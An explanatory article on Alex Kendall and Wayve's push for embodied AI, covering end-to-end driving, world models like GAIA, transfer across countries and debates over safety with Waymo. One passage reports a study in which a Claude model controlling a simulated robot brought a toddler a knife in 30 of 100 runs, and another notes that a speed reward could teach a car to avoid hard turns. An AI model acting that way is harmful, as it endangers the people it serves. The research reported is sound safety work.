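# Alex Kendall on embodied AI as the next frontier beyond language models

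## What does Kendall mean by embodied AI, and why does he expect it to follow language models?

Alex Kendall, a New Zealand engineer, is co-founder and chief executive of Wayve, a London company whose neural networks learn to drive cars. He built a drone at about 15, according to SoftBank Vision Fund's *Reimagining the road to self-driving cars*, a profile by one of his investors. After an engineering degree in Auckland, he went to the University of Cambridge in 2014 for a doctorate in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. His best-known work there, with Vijay Badrinarayanan and Roberto Cipolla, was SegNet, a neural network that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, tree, pedestrian and so on. It was trained on only 300 labelled images of Cambridge but also worked on streets around the world. Kendall co-founded Wayve in 2017, aged 25, while writing up his thesis.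 By July 2026 the company had raised $2.8 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), and that September Wayve (2026) announced supervised autonomous rides in London with Uber.

Kendall's subject is embodied AI, or physical AI, which senses the physical world and acts in it through a machine such as a car or a robot. He contrasts it with large language models like those behind ChatGPT, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In the abstract of his Cambridge Philosophical Society lecture, *Building Embodied Intelligence*, he classed language models as "cognitive AI" and listed what changes once AI has a body: the environment has no fixed limits, nobody can undo a physical action, and the economics of deployment differ greatly from those of pure software.

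Kendall uses "embodied AI" in both a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, which Yee gives in *AV 2.0, the Next Big Wayve in Self-Driving Cars*, it means giving AI a physical interface, so connecting a finished language model to a robot would count. The stronger sense is the "embodied intelligence" Kendall went to Cambridge to study, the idea that intelligence emerges through action. In this sense, a system becomes intelligent partly by acting. Much of the dispute over his forecast depends on which sense he means.

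Wayve uses end-to-end learning, in which engineers train one neural network to turn sensor data into driving decisions. When Kendall started, most developers split driving into perception, mapping, planning and control, hand-engineered much of each stage, and relied on detailed maps. Wayve calls that approach AV1.0 and its own AV2.0, though Kendall concedes that the line has blurred because every serious developer now uses deep learning somewhere. He wants the single network to generalise, which means performing well in places, situations and vehicles that were absent from the training data. He also wants it to serve as a foundation model, a large model that a company trains once on broad data and then adapts to many uses.

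### The claim and its history

The best-known wording comes from Wayve, Kendall's company, which called embodied AI "the next frontier of AI innovation" when it announced $1.05 billion of new investment in May 2024. The announcement placed embodied AI beyond generative AI and large language models. Kendall's own quotation in that release, which UK Tech News' *Wayve Technologies (t/a Wayve) secures £837 million Series C investment* reproduces, is more modest and discusses earning people's trust and the industry's long trouble in scaling self-driving. He made the bigger claim himself that month in an interview, *Wayve co-founder Alex Kendall on the autonomous future for cars and robots*, where he said he wanted to go well past language models and chatbots to machines that people can hand tasks to, with self-driving as the first example.

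In an undated interview with SoftBank, Kendall said that computer vision had driven the big breakthroughs in AI ten years earlier, and that the last five years had mainly been about language. "I think robotics is going to be the next one," he said. In Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* (2025), he granted that ChatGPT was changing the world but called AI in the physical world "the biggest transformation we go through in our lifetimes". More recent versions of the claim are closer to a sales forecast. In Gradient Dissent's *Uber, Nissan, and Mercedes Chose This Self-Driving Startup* (2026), he said a world in which every vehicle can run without a driver is "clearly the steady state of where we're going".

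Kendall sells the technology whose rise he predicts, and several of these statements come from pages his investors published. His confidence is therefore weak evidence, and the forecast should be judged on the reasons he gives for it. The historical sequence is the weakest of these reasons, because it consists of two eras and a guess at a third, and it isn't clear that the second has ended.

### More data, harder problems

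Kendall told SoftBank that robotics should come next because it brings another level of data, petabytes of video, and poses problems hard enough to force people to build better AI. The argument about data relies on scaling laws, the regular improvement in a model as developers add data and computing power. In Arm's *Tech Unheard Episode 6*, from about 2025, Kendall told Rene Haas, the head of the chip designer, that one of the clearest findings at Wayve was that scaling laws hold in robotics too.

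Unlike a chatbot in a data centre, a robot has to run its model in real time on whatever computer it carries, and the model receives only the information that the robot's sensors pick up. Kendall put the baseline computing power for the cars he works with at about 200 trillion operations per second. He thought this was enough for hands-off driver assistance, in which the human supervises throughout. He left open whether it would be enough for eyes-off driving, in which the human may look away under set conditions.

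When Haas asked whether computing or sensors held eyes-off driving back, Kendall answered that today the limit is intelligence. He used a thought experiment to argue that a person could still drive a modern car with its windows blacked out if shown only what its sensors register. This is a decent argument about sensors but a weaker one about computing, because the person is using a human brain, and nobody knows how much of a brain's work will fit on a car's chip.

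Kendall does not think Wayve can rely on scaling up its current approach alone. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he said that scaling it without limit would surely produce a car that drives itself anywhere, but that a model with unlimited training data is little more than a lookup table and nobody could pay for it. So he wants methods that learn more from each hour of driving. He named four things that drive performance (data, computing, algorithms and the robot's hardware) and said that Wayve has to improve all four. He answered "Absolutely" when asked whether physical AI still needs major research breakthroughs.

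Kendall told Haas that he shares many of the views of Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who invested in Wayve in 2019 and has long urged the field to look past language models. In particular, he expects the next jump to come from representation learning, which means improving how a network forms its own internal description of a scene. He reasons that if a system can understand a scene and predict what happens next, acting in it should be comparatively easy. He expects only small gains from new network architectures. But he doesn't agree with LeCun on everything, since he still sees much to gain from scaling what he has, and he feeds his driving model text. He also admitted that on a recent demonstration drive, LeCun kept pressing him on algorithms until Kendall could go no deeper.

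Kendall does not resolve a tension in his argument. Hard problems attract good researchers and may well lead to the next ideas, but they are also the usual reason a technology arrives late.

### Why cars come first

Kendall gives several reasons for starting with cars. The first is need, since road crashes kill more than a million people a year. The second is that carmakers already put cameras, radar and capable computers into ordinary production models, so Wayve can supply the software without building the cars. He told Sequoia Capital that surround cameras, surround radar and a front lidar (a laser rangefinder) now cost under $2,000 in total. He told Haas that cars also have a global supply chain, available data, a compelling business case and existing regulation. He thinks all of these are still at an early stage for healthcare, factory and household robots.

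Cars also offer a scale that is hard to match. In *Wayve's road to industrial scale*, a page from Eclipse, another Wayve investor, Kendall says 90 million new cars are sold each year and expects them to give people their first large-scale experience of embodied AI.

That experience will be modest at first. Popa (2026) reported in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* that the company will put Wayve's system into production cars within two years, but as driving assistance on city streets and motorways, with no claim to autonomy. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that moving through space is becoming possible well before manipulation, the handling of objects with an arm or hand, which lacks data, supply chains and a good sense of touch. He guessed that manipulation was about where self-driving was in 2015. In 2017, he recalled, everyone thought self-driving was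 a year away. If the comparison is right, useful household robots could be a decade off, and predicting them sooner would repeat the mistake people made about self-driving in 2017.

### A hundred petabytes against one

As evidence, Kendall told Haas that Wayve was putting together a dataset of more than 100 petabytes, compared with the roughly one petabyte (a million gigabytes) that people often say GPT-4 trained on.

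Both figures are rough. Kendall acknowledges that the one for GPT-4 is hearsay. It looks too high, since a petabyte of plain English would be roughly 170 trillion words, so the gap in bytes may be even wider than he says. Ingenia reported that Wayve's models train on tens of petabytes, which is a different measure from how much data the company has collected.

The bigger problem is measuring the data in bytes. A car with seven two-megapixel cameras, each recording ten frames a second at three bytes per pixel, produces about 25 gigabytes during one minute at a red light. That is as many bytes as four billion words of English, yet nearly every frame repeats the one before. Compression software can use that repetition to shrink the recording enormously while losing little that a driver would care about. Kendall said that recordings from cars with cameras, radar and lidar dominate the 100 petabytes,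 compared with the highly compressed footage from dash cams. Those recordings do hold more information, such as distances and a view to the rear, but part of the difference in size is due to file format.

Text is much more condensed. Somebody thought each sentence worth writing down, and one line about stopping distances in a driving manual summarizes a very large number of drives. But video records details that nobody bothers to write down, such as the wobble of a cyclist who is about to turn, and a driving model needs them. There is no fixed rate for converting bytes of video into bytes of text, so a hundred times the bytes could hold much more usable information than GPT-4 had, or less.

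Kendall seems to know that the variety of data matters more than the volume. He told Sequoia Capital that the amount of data is enormous, "but it's the diversity that's really key", and described tools that search the recordings for unusual events and scenes the model handles badly, then focus training on them. His own career also suggests that volume isn't decisive. SegNet had 300 images, and Ingenia describes an early Wayve model that could drive round the block in Cambridge and obey traffic lights after less than 40 hours of driving data. The data argument is stronger without the ratio. Cameras capture things that text leaves out, and tens of millions of cars already have them.

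### Beyond language models, or built on them?

Wayve's phrase about "going beyond" language models dates from 2024, when a chatbot could do very little with a robot. Language models can now do more. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had general-purpose language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. On each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice runs, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then scored on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

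Scores varied widely by task. Astra had perfect scores for playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation run. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. These results fit Kendall's view that moving around comes before handling objects, although the conveyor result shows the order is not strict.

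Simulated tasks are easier than real ones, but there are also results from real robots. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected Astra to a G1 robot through a library of ready-made skills such as walking, picking up objects and opening drawers. The robot tidied a kitchen it had never seen and fetched some medicine, with no further training of its movements. Huxiu's Chinese analysis, *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), reports that Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time when controlling a robot directly, and 74.8% with the help of OpenAI's coding agent. It ranks both results above those of the specialised models that robotics companies train for the purpose. If robotics is the next frontier, then some of the progress there is coming from extending language models.

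How well a language model can control a robot depends heavily on what sits between the model and the motors. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. *Robot-Use Agents* notes the long delay between a language model's commands and doubts the model's reliability where safety is at stake. A kitchen robot can stand still while it waits for the next command, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 14 metres every second. Wayve's driving network has to take in tens of millions of numbers ten times a second.

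Good conduct in text does not reliably carry over to controlling a robot either. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on the same everyday situations, both as written hypotheticals and in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the hypotheticals. In the simulation, Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers attribute such failures largely to models not understanding their surroundings. Because they designed the tests to provoke failure, the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, the difference between the written and simulated results is the sort of gap one would expect if Kendall's stronger sense of embodiment is right and some competence comes only from acting.

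Kendall treats language as an aid to embodied AI, not a rival. He credits the breakthroughs in language models with persuading the car industry to consider an approach it had dismissed for years. When his team proposed a language project in 2021, he first refused, saying that start-ups need focus, but they persuaded him. The result was LINGO, a model that drives and can discuss its driving. He now says that including text early in training helps the network better understand what it sees. He told SoftBank that the training text for Wayve's system includes the British government's road code, as well as science, literature and ethics.

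It is still unclear who will supply the general intelligence. Kendall expects it to grow out of driving and spread to other machines, and Wayve has hired Alex Toshev to build a robotics team, according to Futurum's *Wayve Bets on General Robotics With a Marquee Research Hire*. OpenAI, which closed its robotics group years ago, has rebuilt a humanoid laboratory and is starting from language models instead. Most people at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference, expected general and specialised models to divide the work, according to Huxiu.

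## How does one learned model drive many kinds of car, and could it run other robots?

Kendall's hope that general intelligence will emerge from driving depends on how his cars learn to drive. He gave Sequoia Capital an example from that day's test drive, when a road worker was rolling out something like a carpet at a pedestrian crossing. The worker didn't intend to step into the road, and the car had to decide whether it could pass without giving way.

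In a simplified AV1.0 system, a perception module would detect the worker and pass on a short description, perhaps "pedestrian, standing, one metre from the kerb". A detailed map would show the crossing. The planning module would apply the rule for pedestrians at crossings, and the car would stop and wait for someone who isn't going to cross. Engineers could add an exception for road workers, and later another for people chatting at the kerb, but no such rule could use the clues a human driver would, such as where the worker is looking, because the description leaves them out.

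In AV2.0, one network takes in images and outputs a path and speed. Training adjusts the whole network at once. If a road worker's posture helps predict what human drivers did in similar scenes, the network can learn to use it without anyone defining what a road worker is. It can also learn to use a misleading clue, which engineers may struggle to find.

Real systems are less clear-cut than this because the older companies now combine deep learning with hand-designed interfaces and detailed maps. Waymo (2026), the American robotaxi company, also uses a learned model to simulate rare road scenes, a technique central to Wayve's approach.

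### Why copying good drivers isn't enough

The simplest way to train a driving network is imitation. Engineers record what the sensors picked up at each moment, *o*, and what the human driver did, *a*. The network's action is π(*o*; θ), where θ stands for all its adjustable numbers, or parameters. Training looks for the θ that makes the average squared gap between the network and the human as small as possible:

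minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(oᵢ; θ) − aᵢ‖²

The recordings mostly show competent drivers staying in their lanes. If the network lets the car drift slightly left, the camera view no longer quite matches anything in the recordings, so the network's next action is likely to be a little worse and the drift grows.

As a rough calculation, suppose a network makes T decisions, with a small chance ε of a first mistake at each one, and every decision after that mistake is also bad. The expected number of bad decisions is then about εT²/2, compared with εT if the network recovered at once. At ten decisions a second and one mistake in 100,000, a minute of driving would contain 0.006 bad decisions on average with instant recovery and 1.8 without it. Real cars fall somewhere between these extremes, so a low error on recorded drives is a poor guide to how a car will behave on its own.

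*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) raised two more problems with imitation. Nobody can record an expert's response to every situation, and experts differ, for example in which lane they choose. A model trained with squared error learns to average their actions, so if half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the model drives into it.

Their alternative was reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward. The network received one camera image plus the car's speed and steering angle, but not the position of the lane, and it chose a steering angle and a target speed. The reward was forward speed, and each attempt ended when the safety driver took over, so the total reward amounted to the distance the car had covered by then.

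The algorithm had an "actor", which chose each action, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward would follow from it. Training shifted the actor towards actions with higher estimates. The team added random noise to the steering and speed so that the car would try different actions, though more noise also made the safety driver less comfortable. If an attempt ended for a reason other than the car's driving, such as another motorist wanting to use the road, the safety driver could delete it from the training.

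The real car learned to follow a lane within a handful of attempts, with all the computing done on board. In a simulator, the same method reliably took no more than ten attempts. The car learned from getting into positions that a good driver would avoid, an experience that imitation alone does not provide.

But lane following is among the easiest parts of driving. Kendall and colleagues also noticed that their reward could teach a car to avoid harder manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain. A more basic limit is that the method learns from failures. Nobody would let a car learn about children running into the road that way, so the method needs a setting where failures do no harm.

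### Practising in a predicted world

A world model, which predicts how a scene will change, including in response to the machine's own actions, can provide that. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes the usual loop. An encoder compresses sensor data into a short internal description. The driving policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next description, and the policy acts again on that prediction. Over many rounds, the policy practises a simulated stretch of driving. Oh adds that the world model is separate from any particular goal, so engineers can reuse it for a new task by changing the reward.

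Wayve first tested the idea on the road in 2018. Kendall says the model had about 100,000 parameters and predicted a road image of 30 by 3 pixels, and that his team trained a driving policy inside it. The training data came from sunny days in Cambridge, but the car could also drive in the rain without reflections in puddles disrupting it, Packt reported. The low resolution may have helped, since a 90-pixel image can show little detail in reflections.

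GAIA-1 came five years later and borrowed its method from language models. Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA-1*, a paper Kendall co-wrote, turned driving video into tokens, the small units that language models use for pieces of text. The process had three steps:

1. A tokenizer with 0.3 billion parameters converts each frame into a grid of 576 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 8,192. Up to 32 text tokens can describe the scene, and two numbers give the car's speed and the curvature of its path.
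2. A world model with 6.5 billion parameters predicts the next image token from all the earlier image, text and action tokens. It works on about four seconds of driving at a time, which comes to 15,860 tokens.
3. A decoder with 2.6 billion parameters turns the predicted tokens back into smooth video at 25 frames a second.

The researchers trained GAIA-1 on 4,700 hours of driving, or about 420 million images, recorded in London between 2019 and 2023. They also found a scaling law that let them accurately predict the full model's performance by fitting a curve to the results of much smaller models. This supports Kendall's claim that scaling laws hold outside language. However, they measured how well the model predicts image tokens, and a system could get better at that without driving any better.

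In the test most relevant to imitation's weakness, the researchers made the simulated car steer out of its lane, which the expert drivers in the training data would not have done. GAIA-1 produced plausible video of the result, and in one case an oncoming vehicle swerved to avoid a collision. That is impressive, but the evidence is a set of chosen examples, and plausible video can still be wrong about how real drivers would react. If simulated drivers swerve more readily than real ones, a policy trained among them will learn to take risks.

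GAIA-1 also ran too slowly for real-time use. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced token-by-token prediction with an 8.4-billion-parameter model that represents video with continuous numbers and learns to turn noise into a future scene. During training, the researchers mix a real future *x* with random noise ε to get τ*x* + (1 − τ)ε, where τ lies between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict *x* − ε, the direction from the noise to the real future. To generate video, it starts with pure noise and moves in the predicted direction in small steps.

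GAIA-2 can produce up to five matching camera views of roads in Britain, the United States and Germany. Engineers can set the weather, the road layout and the positions of other road users, so they can stage a particular hazard and vary it. GAIA-3 followed in December 2025. It has 15 billion parameters, and James (2025) reported that Wayve built it mainly to evaluate driving systems. It trained on about ten times as much data as GAIA-2, according to EVMagz, and can generate "what-if" versions of dangerous situations.

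Kendall does not expect simulation to replace real driving. He told Arm that the best simulators learn from real data and are valuable because they recombine it in new ways. A simulator might, for example, place a cyclist from one recording in the fog of another. This limit is sensible because a world model has little basis for predicting an event unlike anything in its recordings.

Kendall makes a bolder claim for world models, that training the system to predict what happens next is why the car edges forward at a blind turn until it can see, and why it slows down in fog. That may be so, but careful human drivers do both, and a network could have learned the habit by copying them.

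### What language adds

LINGO is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces actions, often with explanations in words. Text might help such a network understand a scene. For example, a recording of a car stopping behind a bus leaves open whether it stopped for the bus, a red light or a passenger about to step out. A sentence can specify which, and it can link that stop with thousands of others that look different but happened for the same reason.

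Kendall also sees uses for passengers, who could ask the car to hurry up, and for engineers or regulators, who could question it about its decisions. When he spoke to Sequoia Capital in 2025, the demonstrations ran on computers outside the car because the computers in cars at the time were too small. He expected Nvidia's Thor chip, planned for Wayve's next development vehicle, to be large enough.

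### One base model, many cars

Wayve trains one large model on data from many vehicles and countries, then adapts it to each customer's sensors, onboard chip and preferred driving style. Some cars have only cameras, while others also have radar and lidar. Kendall says the base model accounts for more than 99% of the cost, time and effort, so adding another carmaker should take little extra money, time or effort.

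The figure seems to cover building the model but not a carmaker's other costs. Popa reported that engineers from both companies had to fit the software to Mercedes-Benz's hardware, operating system and map interfaces. Somebody also has to prove that every new combination is safe.

The best evidence that the base model carries over comes from Wayve's moves to new countries. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the model approached its British performance after 500 hours of American data collected over eight weeks. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* described the two as equal, while Kendall put the American result within 10% of Wayve's best. The published results track the model's loss, the error that training tries to reduce, which indirectly measures how a car behaves in traffic.

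The model had already learned to drive on the right when it reached Germany, and before it had any German data it did three times as well as it had on arrival in the United States. Kendall says each new market needs "exponentially less data", but a handful of countries is too few to show that the decline is exponential.

Wayve said its performance in Japan doubled within a month when local recordings made up only 1% of the training data, according to EVMagz. A later version with 2% Japanese data also improved in Britain, by up to 150%. The British gains suggest that driving data from abroad teaches the model something general, although a newer model might have improved anyway. Kendall gives the example of a Nissan in Tokyo that journalists rode in four months after Wayve first got the vehicle and first drove in the city.

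Wayve's tour of new cities is a harder test because the company did not retrain the model along the way. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) covers the tour's first 90 cities, visited in 90 days, and more than 10,000 hours of driving, half of it in dense urban areas. The test fleet had never driven in 62% of the cities, but Wayve had some partner data for most of those. Only 14%, or about 13 cities, were entirely new to the model.

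By the end of 2025 the total had passed 500 cities, without tuning for any of them, according to the funding release that Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan published in February 2026. A human supervised all 10,000 hours and could take over, but Wayve didn't say how often that happened. The tour therefore shows that the model can operate almost anywhere with a human ready to step in, which is what driver assistance requires, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can drive without one.

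Kendall divides driving into safety, flow (how smooth the ride is) and utility (navigation, signs and local rules). He says safety and flow are almost uniform across countries, but utility has been harder for the model because signs, languages and driving cultures differ.

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, has also reported this kind of transfer. It said its model drove a new Volvo truck on highways and city streets "from the very first mile", with no new data and no further training. If that holds up, good learned drivers may generally be able to move between vehicles, which would make this ability less of an advantage for Wayve.

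Nissan plans to be the first to sell the system, as driver assistance in 2027. Mercedes-Benz signed its production agreement in September 2026, also for driver assistance. Popa noted that Mercedes already sells Drive Pilot, which lets the driver look away on German motorways at up to 95 kilometres an hour, though only in the right-hand lane, behind another vehicle and above 4°C. Wayve's system will work in far more places, but the driver must keep watching the road. Both carmakers also invested in Wayve in February 2026, so they have a financial stake in its success. Kendall wants to move on to eyes-off and driverless versions with the same manufacturers.

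### From roads to robot hands

Kendall says his system is becoming a "general purpose navigation agent", which should produce a safe path given any sensor view and a destination. Extending it to trucks or delivery robots is a fairly small step, since they must also reach a destination without hitting anything.

Manipulation is a much larger step. Kendall told Ingenia that learning to handle objects would improve the AI's driving, and vice versa.

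Wayve has only begun to test this. It set up Wayve Labs under its chief scientist, Jamie Shotton, to take its research beyond cars, as Self Driving Cars 360's *Wayve launches new AI lab* reported. In June 2026, it hired Andrea Tagliasacchi to lead the lab's work on 3D world models (Wayve, 2026). The robotics team is newer. In August, Wayve advertised for a founding member to choose, build and maintain the robots (*Principal Roboticist, Robot Foundation Model*, 2026). The planned machines include two-armed robots, arms on wheeled bases and humanoids. That month Wayve also hired Alex Toshev to lead the team. He had co-led SayCan, a Google project that used language models to plan robots' tasks. The team has not yet published results from a robot.

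Driving data doesn't cover handling objects, because a good driver avoids touching things, while a robot hand has to touch them and judge how much force to use. Gaba, Rana and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* that a robot can use touch sensors to measure contact forces, sense surfaces and check whether its grip is stable, so that it can hold something delicate without crushing or dropping it. Ordinary driving data contains nothing similar. The actions differ too, since GAIA represents a car's motion with two numbers, while the humanoid in the language-model tests has 29 joints. Driving footage could plausibly teach more general things, such as how objects move, how far away they are, and that they still exist when hidden.

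Recent work shows that training on video can help with robot control. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) adapts a model trained on general video, images and audio to predict a robot's actions and their results. It achieved the highest success rate on RoboLab-120, a robotics leaderboard, with less than half the parameters of the previous best open model. Runway's *Praxis-1* also uses video training to control real robots.

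Models are also getting better at transferring between robot bodies. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) introduced a model that can operate two-armed robots it has never encountered, without demonstrations from them. The company also explained that cars came first because people found them useful before they had any autonomy, so millions of drivers produced data, whereas most robots have to work well before anyone buys them.

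These results support Kendall's broader claim that physical skills can carry over from one setting to another. They give less support to his claim that driving is the place to start, because Black Forest Labs and Runway achieved their results using general video. Such video can show hands opening jars and folding clothes, which dash cams rarely capture. A fair test would train two robot models on the same general video and robot demonstrations, add driving data to one of them, and compare how well they handle objects. Wayve is well placed to run this test because it has a driving archive and a new robotics team.

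## How does Kendall propose to make a learned driver safe, and what do his critics say?

Kendall has reasons both to delay a learned driver and to deploy it soon. Nobody can undo a collision, which is a reason to hold the driver back until its developer can show that it is safe. But 1.3 million people already die on the roads each year, according to the figure Kendall gave in *Wayve*, an interview with SoftBank, one of his investors. If learned drivers turn out to be safer than people, each year of delay will also mean deaths that they could have prevented.

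Kendall thinks self-driving could eliminate these deaths because people cause nearly all crashes. He told SoftBank that human error accounts for more than 99.6% of them. He was less sure when he spoke to Sequoia Capital, acknowledging that statistics differ and putting the figure at 95% or above. Other causes, such as burst tyres and black ice, would explain one crash in 250 at 99.6% and one in 20 at 95%, more than twelve times as many.

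He gave no source for either number. The best-known figure of this kind is 94%, from a survey by the American road safety agency, NHTSA, whose investigators studied 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. They gave each crash a "critical reason", the last failure in the chain of events before it, and assigned 94% of those reasons to drivers. NHTSA warned against treating the critical reason as the cause of the crash. If a driver misjudges a gap at a badly designed junction, investigators can assign the critical reason to the driver, although a better junction might also have prevented the crash.

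Even a correct figure wouldn't show that a machine would have avoided the crashes. It leaves out the crashes that human drivers prevented and any new kinds of mistake that a machine would make. It also combines very different errors. In Great Britain in 2025, police recorded alcohol as a factor in 13% of fatal collisions, drugs in 12% and phone distraction in 3%, according to road.cc, a cycling news site (some collisions involve more than one factor). A computer doesn't drink or text, but it can fail to notice a motorcyclist or misjudge a gap. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, went back to the NHTSA survey and estimated that only about a third of the crashes came purely from failures of perception or from incapacity, such as falling asleep. To prevent the rest, a machine would have to make better decisions than people do.

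### Faults and bad decisions

SoftBank Vision Fund reported that Kendall's rivals warned that an end-to-end system without guardrails could suffer the equivalent of hallucinations. A language model that hallucinates produces fluent text that is false. A driving model might brake for a pedestrian who isn't there or, much worse, keep driving smoothly towards a real one.

Kendall accepts that this is a real problem and that scale won't fix it. "We can't just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away," he told Sequoia Capital. He wants an architecture that still learns everything from data but is "safe by design", so that Wayve can build a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

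That argument has to cover two kinds of failure. Functional safety deals with faults in hardware and software, such as a camera cable working loose or a program freezing. Engineers list the faults, estimate how likely each is, and add detection and backups so the car can still stop safely. Wayve's job advertisement *Safety System Engineer* describes this work as covering both the driving system and its integration into vehicle platforms. Wayve can't do this work alone, because the brakes, steering and power supply belong to the carmaker.

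Behavioural safety deals with bad decisions by a system whose parts all work, as when the network misreads a cyclist's glance over the shoulder. This is the harder half of safety for a learned driver, because engineers can list the parts of a car but not everything that might happen on a road. In driver assistance, the supervising human is supposed to catch such mistakes. Once the human is allowed to look away, nobody is watching for them, and Kendall notes that the manufacturer can then take on liability for the drive.

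He argues that radar and lidar help with both kinds of failure. He thinks a car with only cameras, like the one he had just shown his Sequoia hosts, can drive as well as a human. But he wants to do better than that, and he says some crashes can be prevented only by a car that perceives more than vision allows. Radar doesn't need light, for example, so it can detect a stopped lorry when low sun has dazzled the cameras. For eyes-off and driverless cars, he says the extra sensors also provide "the necessary redundancy".

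Redundancy works best when the backups fail for different reasons, but Wayve's sensors all rely on a single network to interpret their data. Radar can compensate for mud on a camera lens, but it can't help if the network has learned to ignore the radar return from a stopped lorry.

### Should people write some of the limits by hand?

Many engineers want hand-written limits because a network trained on human driving learns people's bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs. Kendall's rivals would add code to forbid this. Wayve has resisted such fixes, and Silvius Rus, its head of engineering, told SoftBank Vision Fund that the company would rather teach the system to use judgment and then rely on that judgment.

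Stop signs are an easy case because the law is clear. A more general limit might require the car to be able to stop within the clear road ahead. At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres per second) that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 17 metres to stop. A few lines of code could reject any path that leaves less room than that, and an engineer could prove that the code always does so.

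The rule's weakness is that a neural network has to estimate the "clear road ahead", so the rule doesn't help if the network misses a pedestrian. It can also cause unnecessary hard braking. When a van merges 12 metres in front at the same speed, a good driver eases off gently, while a car obeying the rule brakes hard and may get hit from behind. Engineers could write an exception for moving vehicles, then another for vehicles that might brake suddenly, but such exceptions would soon make the rule complicated and hard to prove.

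Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI and Kendall's former collaborator at Cambridge, made much the same complaint to Reuters in an article republished by Claims Journal. He said pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its authors didn't foresee. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that people still ask him for end-to-end AI with hard constraints or safety guarantees. He thinks combining a rules-based system with a learned one often produces the worst of both or just adds cost and complexity.

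Waymo disagrees. It now uses end-to-end learning too, but keeps rules and detailed maps. "End-to-end models aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale," the company said in July 2026. Like Kendall, Waymo says it builds safety in from the start. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes safety as central to how the company engineers its models "from the ground up". Kendall and Waymo disagree about whether the design should include limits that people wrote.

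According to Claims Journal, Wayve's end-to-end system produces a "safety map" of the traffic situation as it unfolds and identifies safe paths through it. Engineers can compare the map with what happened next and look for errors, so the system differs from the simplest version of AV2.0, which takes in images and outputs a path.

The map protects people more if its errors are independent of the driving network's. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous path once in 100,000 situations. If a separate check misses 1% of those paths, one gets through in every 10 million situations. But if the check relies on the same internal description of the scene, it will tend to be wrong at the same moments. If it misses 90% of the dangerous paths, one gets through in about every 111,000 situations, which is hardly better than having no check. A learned map could come close to being a separate safeguard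 if Wayve trained it separately, fed it from different sensors and let it veto a path. None of these points is clear from the published description, and they matter more than whether the check consists of rules or a network.

### Waymo's record

Waymo has by far the better evidence. In September 2026 it published an analysis of more than 270 million miles travelled without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas up to the end of June. Its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, regardless of who was at fault, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. There were 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. Waymo estimates the total reduction at 841 injury crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had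 about 1,025.

These are Waymo's own calculations, but Quartz (2026) reported that the underlying research was peer-reviewed and that federal safety authorities receive the crash data. Quartz also noted the limitation that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's benchmark, human crash rates on surface streets, is fair for city driving but is little use for judging how the cars would do on country roads. Still, if the Insurance Institute's estimate of a third is about right, an 82% reduction is far more than a machine would achieve just by staying awake and sober.

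Wayve cannot yet have a comparable record, because humans supervise its rides. Popa (2026) explained in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the London cars need a human supervisor because they carry private hire licences. Even a record with no crashes would therefore reflect the human and the machine together. As on the world tour, it would be more useful to know how often the safety driver intervened and how many of those interventions prevented a crash.

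Waymo's results make it hard to argue that hybrids are the worst of both worlds for safety. They don't refute Kendall's complaint about cost and complexity, since Waymo took more than a decade to reach about a dozen cities. It is also unclear how much the hand-written rules contribute, because nobody has published results for a similar driverless fleet without them. Waymo could help answer this by publishing how often its rules override the learned model, along with simulations of what would have happened if they hadn't.

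### Can anyone tell why the car did that?

When Kendall pitched end-to-end driving in Wayve's early years, people told him it was unsafe and that nobody could understand what it was doing. He now says the second objection was reasonable five or ten years ago but is out of date, because engineers have good tools for studying how these networks reason. He also thinks it is naive to expect to trace an outcome in a complex intelligent machine to a single line of code.

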